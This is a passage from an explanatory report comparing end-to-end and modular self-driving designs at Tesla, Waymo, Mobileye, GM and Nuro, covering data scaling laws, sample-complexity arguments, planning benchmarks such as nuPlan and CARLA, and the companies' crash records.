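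That reply shows that the route is possible, but not that Tesla has completed it. A shared program can be good enough with a supervisor and still fail too often without one. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that the company's ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area uses the supervised product. On an earlier 2026 call, Tesla named rigorous validation as the factor limiting its robotaxi expansion.

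Waymo's warning also has little to do with network architecture. General Motors (GM), like Waymo, rejects a pure end-to-end network, yet Agarwal says GM will build everything from basic driver assistance to driverless personal cars on one system. Dolgov himself sounds less absolute in Yifan's report. He accepts that a Level 2 company could reach Level 4, but calls the change qualitative because it requires a good simulator and critic as well as a good driver.

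### Mobileye and the 10-million-hour target

Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate components for sensing, planning and acting, each with its own model or models. The company develops these components independently, adds overlapping sensors and algorithms, and writes some safety principles as formal rules. It also uses some end-to-end learning, but doesn't say how much.

In *Autonomous decisions* (2024), Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, and its technology chief, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, defend this design using the standard statistical distinction between bias and variance. A system has high *bias* if its structure prevents it from representing something important, such as a van door when the object list has no field for one. It has high *variance* if it fits its training examples closely but fails on new ones. Mobileye accepts some bias in return for lower variance, while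 a single network avoids the restrictive list but needs far more data to learn reliably.

Mobileye's target with carmakers for "eyes-off" driving is 10 million hours between failures. At that rate, a million cars each driving an hour a day would have one failure every ten days. Shashua told Carrier Management (2024) that the standard must be much higher than for human drivers, because a company that lets someone look at a phone can't blame that person for a crash.

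*The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, an earlier Mobileye article reposted by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, estimates that Americans drive about 50,000 hours between accidents with injuries. The estimate assumes an average speed of only 10 mph, and at 30 mph it would be about 18,000 hours. The target is hundreds of times stricter than either figure.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz put Tesla's v12.3.6 at about 10 hours between critical interventions, a millionth of the 10-million-hour target. That version is old, and a driver's decision to take over doesn't prove that a crash would have followed. Their more general argument is that the last, rare failures take a long time to eliminate. A system might fail in 1,000 different situations, each of which occurs once in a billion hours. Together they would cause one failure per million hours, or one a day in a fleet of a million cars. To reach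 10 million hours between failures, engineers would have to fix 900 of these situations. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate that this would take around three years at one fix a day.

On these assumptions, it would take longer. With 500 situations left, the fleet meets one only every two days, and with 100 left, every ten days. Adding up the expected waits gives about 2,300 days, or more than six years. But a fleet ten times larger would need only about 230 days, and one change might fix many related failures. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz acknowledge that nobody knows the distribution of rare driving situations.

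### Why rare situations are slow to learn

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, add a mathematical argument. Suppose a rare situation makes up a fraction p of the training examples. After T examples, its appearances have pushed the network in the right direction by an amount proportional to pT. Common situations meanwhile push it about at random, because human drivers make different choices that are equally good. Random pushes partly cancel, so they grow only in proportion to √T. Leaving out constants, the useful signal wins when

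pT > √T, or T > 1/p²

A situation that makes up one in 1,000 examples requires about a million examples in total, and one ten times rarer requires 100 million.

*Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) combines this result with a very uneven distribution of situations, in which error falls as T to the power −0.1. Cutting the error from 1% to one in a million would then take 10⁴⁰ times as much data, which is impossible. However, that factor is extremely sensitive to the distribution. With a moderately uneven one, the paper's formula gives a power of −0.25, and the factor falls to 10¹⁶. The proof also concerns a small artificial network trained on examples as they arrive, whereas developers deliberately search for rare ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say their analysis rules out a strategy of simply collecting more data, but not end-to-end learning itself.

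They also argue that a long average time between failures isn't enough. Suppose a car always fails to recognise a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road, but encounters one only every 20 million hours. The car could meet Mobileye's target despite having a fault that engineers can reproduce at will. Mobileye therefore built a software agent called Meteor, which describes a possible failure, such as missing pedestrians whose legs are hidden, then finds or generates similar scenes and tests whether the failure recurs. Training concentrates on the scenario with the worst average error. This method is sensible, but it doesn't require a modular system, as *World Engine* applied a similar idea to an end-to-end network.

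Mobileye's better argument for readable outputs is that training a network to produce them lets it learn from more of its data. A tractor appears somewhere at the roadside far more often than directly in front of the car. A network that must label every tractor can learn from all those sightings, while one trained only on steering and braking learns little from a tractor that doesn't affect how the car drives. Tesla can use this method too, since its network predicts objects as an auxiliary task. In 2024, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz suspected that Tesla was doing so, noting that it had bought 2,000 lidars, presumably to produce accurate labels.

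Mobileye also disputes the claim that end-to-end learning removes hand-written code. Most drivers roll through stop signs, so a network that copies them learns what Mobileye calls "common & incorrect" behaviour. Engineers have to filter out those recordings, and a mistake in the filter may be harder to find than one in the car's software.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz's main precedent was Waymo, which they cited in 2024 as proof that an engineered system could be safe enough. Judging by Waymo's later description of its model, Waymo is a precedent for a structured system, but not for training the parts separately. Mobileye also has a commercial stake in the comparison, since it announced plans for its own robotaxi business in June 2026.

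### GM's compound AI and Nuro's objection to "AV 2.0"

GM uses Mobileye's term for something closer to Waymo's design. In Agarwal's description, shared encoders feed both a trajectory generator and decoders that output tracked objects and a map. The trajectory generator receives those outputs as well as the encoders' embeddings. Guardrails then check the trajectory against physics, drivable space and safety margins.

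Agarwal argues that a single network with only guardrails would still be hard to inspect and validate, so GM also wants structure inside the network. He expects this structure to speed up debugging and reduce the data needed for a given level of performance. These benefits are plausible, but he gives no measurements of them.

Nuro, which supplies the driving system for Uber's planned robotaxis in Lucid cars, objects to rivals dividing the field into generations. Kendall promotes Wayve's approach as "Autonomous Driving 2.0" in his interview with Sequoia Capital, where his host contrasts it with huge hand-coded programs. Nuro co-founder Jiajun Zhu calls "AV 2.0" a myth in the subtitle of *The Architecture Debate* (2026). The label is awkward for Nuro because it makes anything other than a single network sound obsolete.

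Nuro's own system fits neither generation. Tilo Schwarz, its head of autonomy, told Dickmann (2026) that end-to-end learning is the easier way to interpret a police officer's wave, because nobody can code every gesture. But Nuro's system still outputs objects, classes and tracks, so engineers can test whether it detects a particular object in the rain at a given distance. Nuro also kept some of its older software for what co-founder Dave Ferguson called "sanity checking" for clearance and traffic rules (Hawkins, *Why Nuro thinks being a robotaxi ‘second mover’ gives it an advantage*).

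### How different are these designs from Tesla's?

Companies that started with a single network have added some of the same features. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, describes an end-to-end model that also outputs lane markings, traffic lights and objects, with a separate layer to filter out unsafe plans. The companies' own descriptions can be compared as follows:

| Company | Do driving errors train perception? | Readable outputs | Separate check on the trajectory |
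|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Yes | Objects and road layout, used to check driving | Yes |
| GM | Yes | Objects and map, used to plan and check driving | Yes |
| Nuro | At least in part | Objects and tracks, used to enforce limits | Yes |
| PlusAI | Yes | Lanes, lights and objects, as auxiliary outputs | Yes |
| Mobileye | Extent undisclosed | A model of the car's surroundings, used to plan | Yes |
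| Tesla | Yes | Objects and occupied space on request, not needed to drive | Undisclosed |

Understanding AI concludes that the differences are smaller than either side admits, and that Waymo's model would closely resemble Tesla's and Wayve's if Waymo removed the sensor fusion encoder. That would be a large change, however, because the encoder brings in the lidar and radar data and produces the objects Waymo relies on for checking. Without it, Waymo would have a similar learned planner but would lose much of its basis for trusting the result.

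Tesla and Waymo now largely agree that driving errors should be used to train perception, and that predicting objects can help a network learn. They disagree about whether the car should rely on those predictions while it drives. Mobileye differs more from Tesla because it still develops perception and planning as separate layers.

Some of the most visible differences between self-driving systems are in their sensors and maps rather than their architecture. Waymo uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. Developers could feed lidar data to a single end-to-end network or build a modular system around cameras, and Mobileye describes its approach as camera-centric. If a Waymo car avoids a pedestrian whom a Tesla fails to detect, the reason may be the extra sensors rather than the structure of the network.

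## How much does more driving data help?

Tesla and Wayve expect a driving network to keep improving as it learns from more examples. Mobileye doubts that more data alone will ever eliminate the rarest failures. Researchers have begun to test these expectations by training the same kind of network on increasingly large sets of recordings. More data usually brings the network's plans closer to recorded human driving, though each increase helps less than the last. When the network has to drive in a simulator, the improvement sometimes stops early.

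### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula in which error falls with a power of the amount of training data:

error = a / D^b

Here D is the amount of data, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to their results. Halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data. That is about 10 times as much if the exponent b is 0.3, and about 1,000 times as much if b is 0.1.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured an exponent between those two. Working with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, they trained a structured end-to-end network on up to 4 million recordings, about 30,000 hours of driving. The average distance between its planned path and the human driver's fell as the data grew, with an exponent of 0.188. At that rate, halving the error takes about 40 times as much data.

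This formula implies that enough data would bring the error close to zero. That can't be right, because two good drivers may do different things in the same situation. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, therefore added a floor. They trained a simple NVIDIA network on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. It received a front-camera image, the car's current motion and the next manoeuvre, and output a path for the next three seconds. If the error at the end of that path is set to 1 for the smallest dataset, their formula is

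error = 0.543 + 1.358 / hours^0.396

The exponent of 0.396 applies only to the part of the error above 0.543, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.188. At 8,192 hours the formula gives an error of 0.581, which even unlimited data would reduce by less than 7%. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 1% improvement would take another 4,000 hours and a 5% improvement another 273,000.

That floor is partly due to the network's size. With a larger image network, which raised the total from 18 to 32 million parameters, about 3,000 hours of driving were enough to match the error that the smaller network reached with 8,192 hours. Developers who collect more data without enlarging the network may waste much of the extra data.

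### Do the gains carry over to driving?

The largest of these studies, Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), used 447,000 hours of driving. In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language-action models on up to 70 million video frames.

| Study | Training data | What the network received | Error against recordings | Closed-loop simulation |
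|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 10,000 to 4 million recordings | Cameras and lidar | Fell steadily | Safety gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings |
| Naumann and colleagues | 16 to 8,192 hours | Mainly one front camera | Fell towards a floor | No gain after 256 hours |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | Up to 447,000 hours | Objects, lanes and traffic lights | Fell towards a floor | Failures kept falling, towards a floor |
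| Li and colleagues | 70,000 to 70 million frames | Front camera | Depended on the training task | Not tested |

Naumann and colleagues ran an easy closed-loop test on two stretches of simulated highway with hardly any traffic, but the distance the car covered before leaving the road still levelled off at about a kilometre. They attribute this partly to a lack of recovery examples, the problem DAgger was designed to fix. Simulated images also look different from real ones, but altering the training images to narrow that gap did not help.

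In Zheng and colleagues' simulator, which rebuilt 100 recorded scenes in 3D, the scores for efficiency and route-following kept rising with more data. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, then more slowly.

Waymo's result is more encouraging. Baniodeh and colleagues counted a 30-second simulated drive as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures kept falling as they increased the computation used in training. But they enlarged the network and the dataset together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of data. With ten times as much computation, they got the best results from a network about four times larger, trained on nearly three times as many examples.

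Baniodeh and colleagues' networks also received a list of objects and lanes instead of camera images, so their results are evidence about a learned planner, not about end-to-end training. Using a list may also explain part of the difference from Naumann and colleagues' result, because a box looks the same in a simulator as on the road. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the limited list contributes to their error floor, along with the size of the dataset and the overlap between training examples. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents the study as a sign that more data and computation can improve driving on real roads. That is a reasonable hope, but the tests were all in simulation.

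Li and colleagues tested on two models whether a network benefits more from extra data if it also learns to predict images, as EponaV2 does. When the training data grew from 700,000 to 70 million frames, the first model's path error fell by 4% if it learned from human trajectories alone, and by 34% if it also predicted images. The second model's error fell by about a fifth either way. Image prediction reduced both models' collision rates on the largest dataset, but the evidence that it makes extra data more valuable comes mainly from the first model.

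### Why ordinary miles teach little about rare events

Most driving is uneventful. In Naumann and colleagues' dataset, the car kept to its lane 91.8% of the time and changed lanes 3% of the time. An event that happens once in a million miles would appear five or six times in the 5.6 million miles that Waymo used. Doubling the dataset would add another five or six examples, along with millions of miles of driving that the network can already handle.

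Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, looked at what a cloned planner learns as its dataset grows. In closed-loop simulation, the planner improved little beyond about 20,000 nine-second scenes. They also tested whether they could read the future positions of nearby vehicles from the network's internal signals. With more data, the network got better at ignoring vehicles that didn't matter, but in near-collisions it still registered the dangerous vehicle too late. The planner was small and received object positions instead of images, so a larger system might do better.

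Adding the right recordings is much more efficient than adding recordings of all kinds. Zheng and colleagues picked two manoeuvres that their network performed badly, both involving side roads, and doubled the number of examples of each while keeping the total at 2 million. The error on those manoeuvres fell by 9.7% to 16.9%. According to their scaling law, doubling the whole dataset would reduce the average error by about 12%. So a few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen recordings reduced the error on a weak manoeuvre roughly as much as 2 million more recordings of all kinds would be expected to reduce the average error. However, the test was open-loop, so it didn't measure how well the network would drive when controlling a car.

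Someone still has to decide which recordings are worth adding. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, automate this choice with a method called MOSAIC:

1. Divide the available clips into groups, for example by city, and rank the clips within each group by how useful they are likely to be.
2. Train on small samples from each group, and fit a curve that predicts how much n clips from that group would improve the driving score: gain = A × (1 − e^(−n/τ)).
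3. Repeatedly add a clip from whichever group promises the largest gain from the next one.

A is the most that a group can contribute, and τ determines how quickly its benefit runs out. Suppose city clips have A = 4 and τ = 500, and suburban clips have A = 6 and τ = 2,000. The first city clip adds about 4/500 = 0.008 points and the first suburban clip 6/2,000 = 0.003, so the software starts with city clips. After about 490 of them, the next city clip would add only 0.003 points, so the software starts adding suburban clips too.

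In one experiment, MOSAIC, a method for choosing training clips, selected clips from Boston and Singapore first, then Pittsburgh, then Las Vegas. With 4,000 added clips, the network scored 84.3 out of 100 on a measure that combines collisions, traffic rules, progress and comfort. Random selection scored 80.4, and MOSAIC matched that score with over 80% fewer clips. Choosing the clips that the network was least sure about scored only 73.5, so that approach can do worse than random selection. On a second dataset, which people had already filtered for interesting scenes, 2,400 clips chosen by MOSAIC did as well as all 4,141.

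These experiments were tiny by industry standards, since 4,000 ten-second clips amount to 11 hours. They also did not include closed-loop driving. A selection method can only choose from events that some car has recorded, so a large fleet should help.

### What is Tesla's fleet worth?

Elluswamy calls the output of Tesla's fleet a "Niagara Falls of data", equivalent to 500 years of driving every day, Teslarati reports. That is about 4.4 million hours a day, or ten times the dataset in Waymo's study. This is how much the fleet can supply, and Tesla's software then selects the most valuable samples. The figure doesn't show how many samples the company trains on.

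The fleet's main advantage is in finding rare events. According to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (2026), a Chinese news report, Tesla customers were driving about 29 million miles a day with supervised FSD by late April 2026. At that rate, an event that happens once in 10 million miles would occur about three times a day, while Waymo's 5.6 million miles would more likely than not contain no examples.

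Tesla still has to notice the event. *Tesla FSD Production Deployment*, an unofficial compilation, lists several triggers for uploading a clip:

- The driver takes over.
- The software is running passively in "shadow mode" and disagrees with what the human does.
- The car starts a manoeuvre and then abandons it.
- The car crashes or nearly crashes.
- The clip matches a search by engineers, for example for temporary lane markings at construction sites.

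A takeover is especially useful because, as in DAgger, a human shows how to get out of a situation that the network drove into. Shadow mode is less informative. It shows when the software would have acted differently, but the human keeps driving, so nobody learns where the software's choice would have led.

Both methods miss mistakes that cause no reaction. If the car passes a cyclist too closely while the driver is looking elsewhere, the clip may look routine. When the driver does take over, there is no record of what the software would have done next, which is part of Waymo's "false summit" objection. Supervised driving also can't test how the software copes with nobody in the driver's seat, for example when a police officer walks up to the window.

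The amount of driving data has been a poor guide to when Teslas could drive unsupervised. Musk had said that doing so safely would need about 10 billion miles of data, and the fleet passed that total in May 2026. In November, 凤凰网's *特斯拉FSD V15开始推送，马斯克：驾驶能力已超越人类* (2026) noted that customers still had to supervise v15. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, described a near miss between those dates. A driver said that a Tesla running v14.3.7 had failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly drove into a train. We can't tell from one report how often this happens. But a fleet of this size must pass many active crossings, so a shortage of recordings is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

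Ordinary miles help with some things. Tesla now uses its customers' routes to train v15's navigation, mainly near the start and end of a trip, where local habits matter. It also used internet videos to help v15's vision encoder generalise better and get more from its data. Because the network changed too, we can't tell from v15's driving how much the extra miles contributed.

Companies with smaller fleets can compensate for having less driving data. Waymo's study used only manual driving by its own safety drivers, to ensure quality. Baniodeh and colleagues also found that a planner can learn from the other road users its car observes. It learned as much from ten observed miles as from two or three miles of demonstration, although all the observations came from Waymo's own cars. Companies can also generate driving experience in simulation, for example through self-play.

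### Does end-to-end training need exponentially more examples?

Mobileye's case against learning from driving alone began with a theoretical paper. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) argued that an end-to-end system can need exponentially more examples than one made of parts with clear meanings.

Suppose a system may fail in at most a fraction ε of situations. If developers can only observe whether the final driving was right, they need on the order of 1/ε examples to see even one failure. With far fewer, they can't tell a system that meets the target from one that fails twice as often. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect that training such a system would take several orders of magnitude more than 1/ε examples.

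Now suppose that the car hits another vehicle only if three things happen together. The camera software misses the vehicle, the radar software misses it too, and the vehicle is in a dangerous position. If these events have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

probability of all three ≤ c³ × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

The constant c limits how much more likely each event becomes once the others have happened. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's example, each event has a probability of about one in a million and c is 1.1, so the combined probability is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By their formula, about 16 million examples in which none of the three events occurs would establish the individual probabilities with 95% confidence. Testing the combined failure directly to the same standard would take about 10¹⁹ examples.

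The saving depends on c being small. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that a vehicle in a dangerous position is close, and therefore easier to detect, and that unusual vehicles appear more often at the roadside than straight ahead. One exception is the full side of a lorry, which a car mostly sees when the lorry is crossing its path and a miss would be dangerous.

Sensors can also fail together. Suppose the camera and the radar each miss one vehicle in a million. If their failures are independent, the chance that both miss the same vehicle is one in a trillion. If the radar instead misses 1% of the vehicles that the camera misses, the chance rises to one in 100 million. A few million examples would contain only a handful of camera misses and probably no double failure, so engineers couldn't detect the problem from them. A dataset that small is enough only if engineers already know that the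 failures are nearly independent.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also assume that the system almost never fails when all its parts work, except through something like a burst tyre. Supporters of end-to-end learning dispute this because every detector can work correctly and still leave out the van's half-open door.

Recent theory on language models gives a more modest estimate of how much intermediate steps help. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) considers a model that reaches an answer by applying the same rule T times. If the training examples show every step, the number needed doesn't depend on T. If they show only the final answer, the number may stay constant or grow with T, but at most in proportion to it, so a 50-step problem might need 50 times as many examples, not exponentially more. Even when the examples show every step, the number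 needed grows at least as fast as 1/ε. The exponential saving in the 2016 argument therefore comes from assuming independence, not from labelling the steps.

Learning from final answers alone can also take an impractical amount of computation, even when the examples contain enough information to find the rule, as *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) notes. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs an opposite case, in which learning the final answer takes no examples but learning the individual step takes many. Driving has milder versions of this, since a car can steer around an object in the road without knowing whether it is a mattress or a sofa. None of these results applies directly to driving, where the steps differ from one another and human examples are inconsistent.

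Pretraining and auxiliary tasks weaken the 2016 argument further. A network that has already learned from internet images doesn't have to learn from steering commands what a lorry looks like. An auxiliary task such as detecting objects teaches it much the same things as a separate perception module would learn. But the choice of pretraining task matters. When Li and colleagues pretrained models on a large driving dataset and then fine-tuned them on a smaller one with harder manoeuvres, several that had learned only from trajectories did worse than without pretraining, while those that had also learned to predict images did better.

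The argument is therefore strongest against a network trained from scratch on trajectories alone, which neither Tesla nor Waymo builds. Its point about testing is harder to answer, because pretraining doesn't make a one-in-a-billion failure appear sooner. Readable outputs let engineers measure how often a structured end-to-end system misses a vehicle, but they would still need to know how often its other safeguards fail at the same time.

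## Which design drives better in benchmarks and on the road?

No published test appears to compare a modular pipeline with an end-to-end system using the same sensors, training data and roads. Researchers have compared planners in simulators, but some of those planners receive information that no real car would have. Companies have published crash records for cars that differ in much more than their architecture. Two benchmark studies from 2023 changed the debate by suggesting that learned planners drove worse than their scores implied.

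### A rule-based planner wins on nuPlan

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) used nuPlan, a dataset of 1,300 hours of real driving with its own simulator. Each test starts from a recorded scene and lasts 15 seconds. The simulator gives every planner a detailed map and the exact position and speed of each road user, so the tests compare how planners choose a trajectory and do not test perception.

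One entrant was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula more than 20 years old for following the car ahead:

acceleration = a × (1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead, and s* is the gap it should keep. Engineers choose a, the maximum acceleration, and δ, which controls how acceleration falls as the car nears its target speed. With δ = 4, a car at half its target speed on an empty road accelerates at 94% of a. If the gap ahead shrinks to s*, the last term becomes 1 and the car starts to brake.

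Dauner and colleagues built a better planner, PDM-Closed, on top of this formula:

1. Find the centre line of the route on the map.
2. Assume that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction.
3. Use IDM to generate 15 trajectories, from five target speeds and three positions across the lane.
4. Simulate four seconds of each, score the results and follow the best. If even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds, brake hard.

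| Planner | Closed loop, traffic reacts | Closed loop, traffic replays its recording | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| IDM (rules) | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| Recorded human trajectory | 80 | 94 | 100 |

PDM-Closed has no learned parts, yet it beat the best learned planner by 20 points in both closed-loop tests. PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner, although it receives no data about other cars. Its only inputs are the car's own motion and the centre line of its route.

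Dauner and colleagues won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which counted both open-loop and closed-loop scores, by adding a network to their rule-based planner. The network adjusted only the part of the trajectory more than two seconds ahead. This raised the open-loop score but did not affect the driving, because nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds.

The test favoured PDM-Closed in two ways. Its scoring function closely resembles nuPlan's own, whereas most of the learned planners were trained to imitate people. In the reactive test, the surrounding cars also drove by IDM, and nuPlan's designers acknowledge in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) that this may give an IDM planner an unfair advantage. *nuPlan-R* (2025) reran the test with a different simulation of reacting traffic, and the learned planners' scores clearly improved while the rule-based planners' did not. But IDM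 traffic can't account for the whole gap, since PDM-Closed also led by 20 points when the other cars replayed their recorded movements.

The result is good evidence that a hand-written planner with perfect perception can handle ordinary traffic. It has little bearing on Tesla's puddle or the van's half-open door, because a planner on nuPlan receives no information about either. It also doesn't show that PDM-Closed drives better than people. The recorded human trajectory scores only 80 in reacting traffic because a recording can't respond when the other cars behave differently.

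### Good scores on nuScenes without cameras

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a network could plan without any view of the road. The small network, AD-MLP, receives 21 numbers that describe the car's position and heading in four recent frames, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. On nuScenes, AD-MLP's planned path was on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's. VAD, a structured end-to-end network with cameras, averaged 0.37 metres, and UniAD averaged 1.03 metres.

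The turn command includes information about the movement the network has to predict, because researchers derive the command from the recording of the human's drive. The network receives "left" or "right" whenever the driver moved more than two metres sideways within the next three seconds.

AD-MLP's planned paths collided with something in 0.19% of cases and VAD's in 0.14%, a difference of two or three cases out of 4,819. The collision check was also crude. It divided the road into half-metre squares and counted collisions in about 2% of the human drivers' own trajectories, although none of these drivers hit anything.

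Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, repeated the experiment without the past positions, which came from a human's driving rather than the network's. The average error was still 0.35 metres. They found that 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, so continuing as before is usually right. A rule that always continued straight at the current speed had an average error of 0.83 metres, lower than that of a version of UniAD that received no data about the car's own motion.

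They then gave VAD blank images. Its perception failed completely, but its plans hardly changed. When they set the car's reported speed to 100 metres per second, the plans became wildly impractical. VAD had learned to rely on the car's own motion, another case of causal confusion.

Cameras did help keep planned paths on the road, which the usual scores did not measure. Li and colleagues found that paths planned by their network without cameras crossed the edge of the road in 2.93% of cases, against 1.59% for a version of UniAD that also received data on the car's motion. UniAD's designers had used the usual scores to decide which training tasks helped planning, which is another reason to treat their ranking of those tasks as tentative.

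Harder scenes can make open-loop tests more informative. *DriveE2E* (2025) reports that, on a benchmark that recreates real traffic in simulation, AD-MLP had both the largest open-loop error and the worst closed-loop driving of the networks tested. It succeeded in only 1% of the closed-loop tests.

### NAVSIM, Bench2Drive and Waymo's dataset

Later benchmarks address some of these faults. NAVSIM uses real recordings but leaves out most scenes in which a car could score well by carrying on as before. The network outputs one trajectory, which the software simulates for four seconds and scores for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. NAVSIM-v2 adds reconstructed views from nearby starting positions to test whether a network can recover from a small error. This may be why a clone trained with extra recovery examples beat Rowe and colleagues' self-play system on NAVSIM-v2.

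Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator. According to *ReAL-AD* (2025), its 220 routes cover 44 kinds of situation. The main score combines the distance completed with penalties for violations, and a separate success rate gives the share of routes completed without a violation. UniTeD scores almost twice as high as UniAD on Bench2Drive, although both are structured end-to-end systems, so the type of design alone would have predicted very little about either result.

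Waymo's end-to-end dataset concentrates on rare events. The test is still open-loop, but people have rated several possible trajectories for each test scene, so a plan can score well even if the recorded driver did something else, such as passing a mattress on the other side. All three benchmarks help measure progress among end-to-end systems, but they seldom include a modular pipeline that uses the same sensors.

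### Where "54.3 against 23.8" comes from

A 2026 summary of the field contrasts a score of 54.3 for PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner that uses the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), with 23.8 for the best AI model. The scores come from *Self-driving cars* by Atasever, Liu and colleagues (2025), who ran five systems in the CARLA simulator. PDM-Lite had perfect perception because it reads the true positions of cars and pedestrians directly from the simulator. It also has rules for driving around the four types of obstacle that appear in the test.

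| System | Input | Planning method | 17 types of short scenario | Whole routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | True positions and map | Rules | 54.3 | 70.2 |
| InterFuser | Cameras and lidar | Learned path with rule-based speed limits | 23.8 | 60.1 |
| TCP | One front camera | Learned | 12.6 | 70.0 |
| MTR+MPC | True positions and map | Learned forecasts with numerical optimisation | 11.9 | 12.7 |
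| TF++ | Cameras and lidar | Learned | 7.1 | 63.0 |

The comparison is therefore unfair as a test of complete driving systems. Atasever and colleagues acknowledge that PDM-Lite has privileged access. The "best AI model", InterFuser, is also partly rule-based, because its safety module calculates the highest safe speed.

PDM-Lite's large lead disappears on whole routes, where it scored 70.2 and TCP, which uses a single camera, scored 70.0. (Averaging the published results for the three groups of routes gives 74.2 and 73.3 instead.) On the ten longest routes in one simulated town, PDM-Lite scored 43.1, below all three camera-based systems.

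Perfect perception didn't guarantee good driving either. MTR+MPC also took its perception data directly from the simulator, but it drove so cautiously that it completed only about a fifth of the distance on whole routes. Atasever and colleagues attribute this partly to its forecasting network, which was trained on Waymo's recordings of real driving and didn't suit CARLA.

In one scenario, similar to the one with the cyclist and the van, a parked vehicle opens its door into the car's path. PDM-Lite did best but scored only 24.1 out of 100, even though it had perfect information and rules for this situation. None of the others scored more than 2.3.

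These scores also depend heavily on the test version. InterFuser scored 76.18 on CARLA's older leaderboard, according to *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025). To compare the designs fairly, researchers would have to run PDM-Lite on the output of real perception software, including its missed pedestrians and misjudged speeds.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the strongest record on real roads. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. It had 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. These figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

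Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. It bases the human figure on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out motorways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure because NHTSA estimates that drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

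Waymo's comparison with human drivers also doesn't adjust for the time of day, and its human average includes drunk and tired drivers and older cars. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, independently examined Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers removed duplicates and trivial incidents, then judged which crashes a person would typically have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in driverless operation, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

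IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two analyses don't contradict each other, because they count different kinds of crash over different periods, but the size of Waymo's advantage depends on which crashes are counted. It is reasonable to conclude that Waymo's cars injure people less often than the average driver does on those streets.

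### Tesla's robotaxi crashes

Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. The company began removing safety monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January 2026. In July, its AI chief told investors that the cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*).

Tesla's claim depends on what it considers notable, because its reports to NHTSA include driverless crashes from before the claim. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025, 19 with a monitor on board and 24 without. The driverless crashes began in May 2026, with three a month through July, nine in August and six in September.

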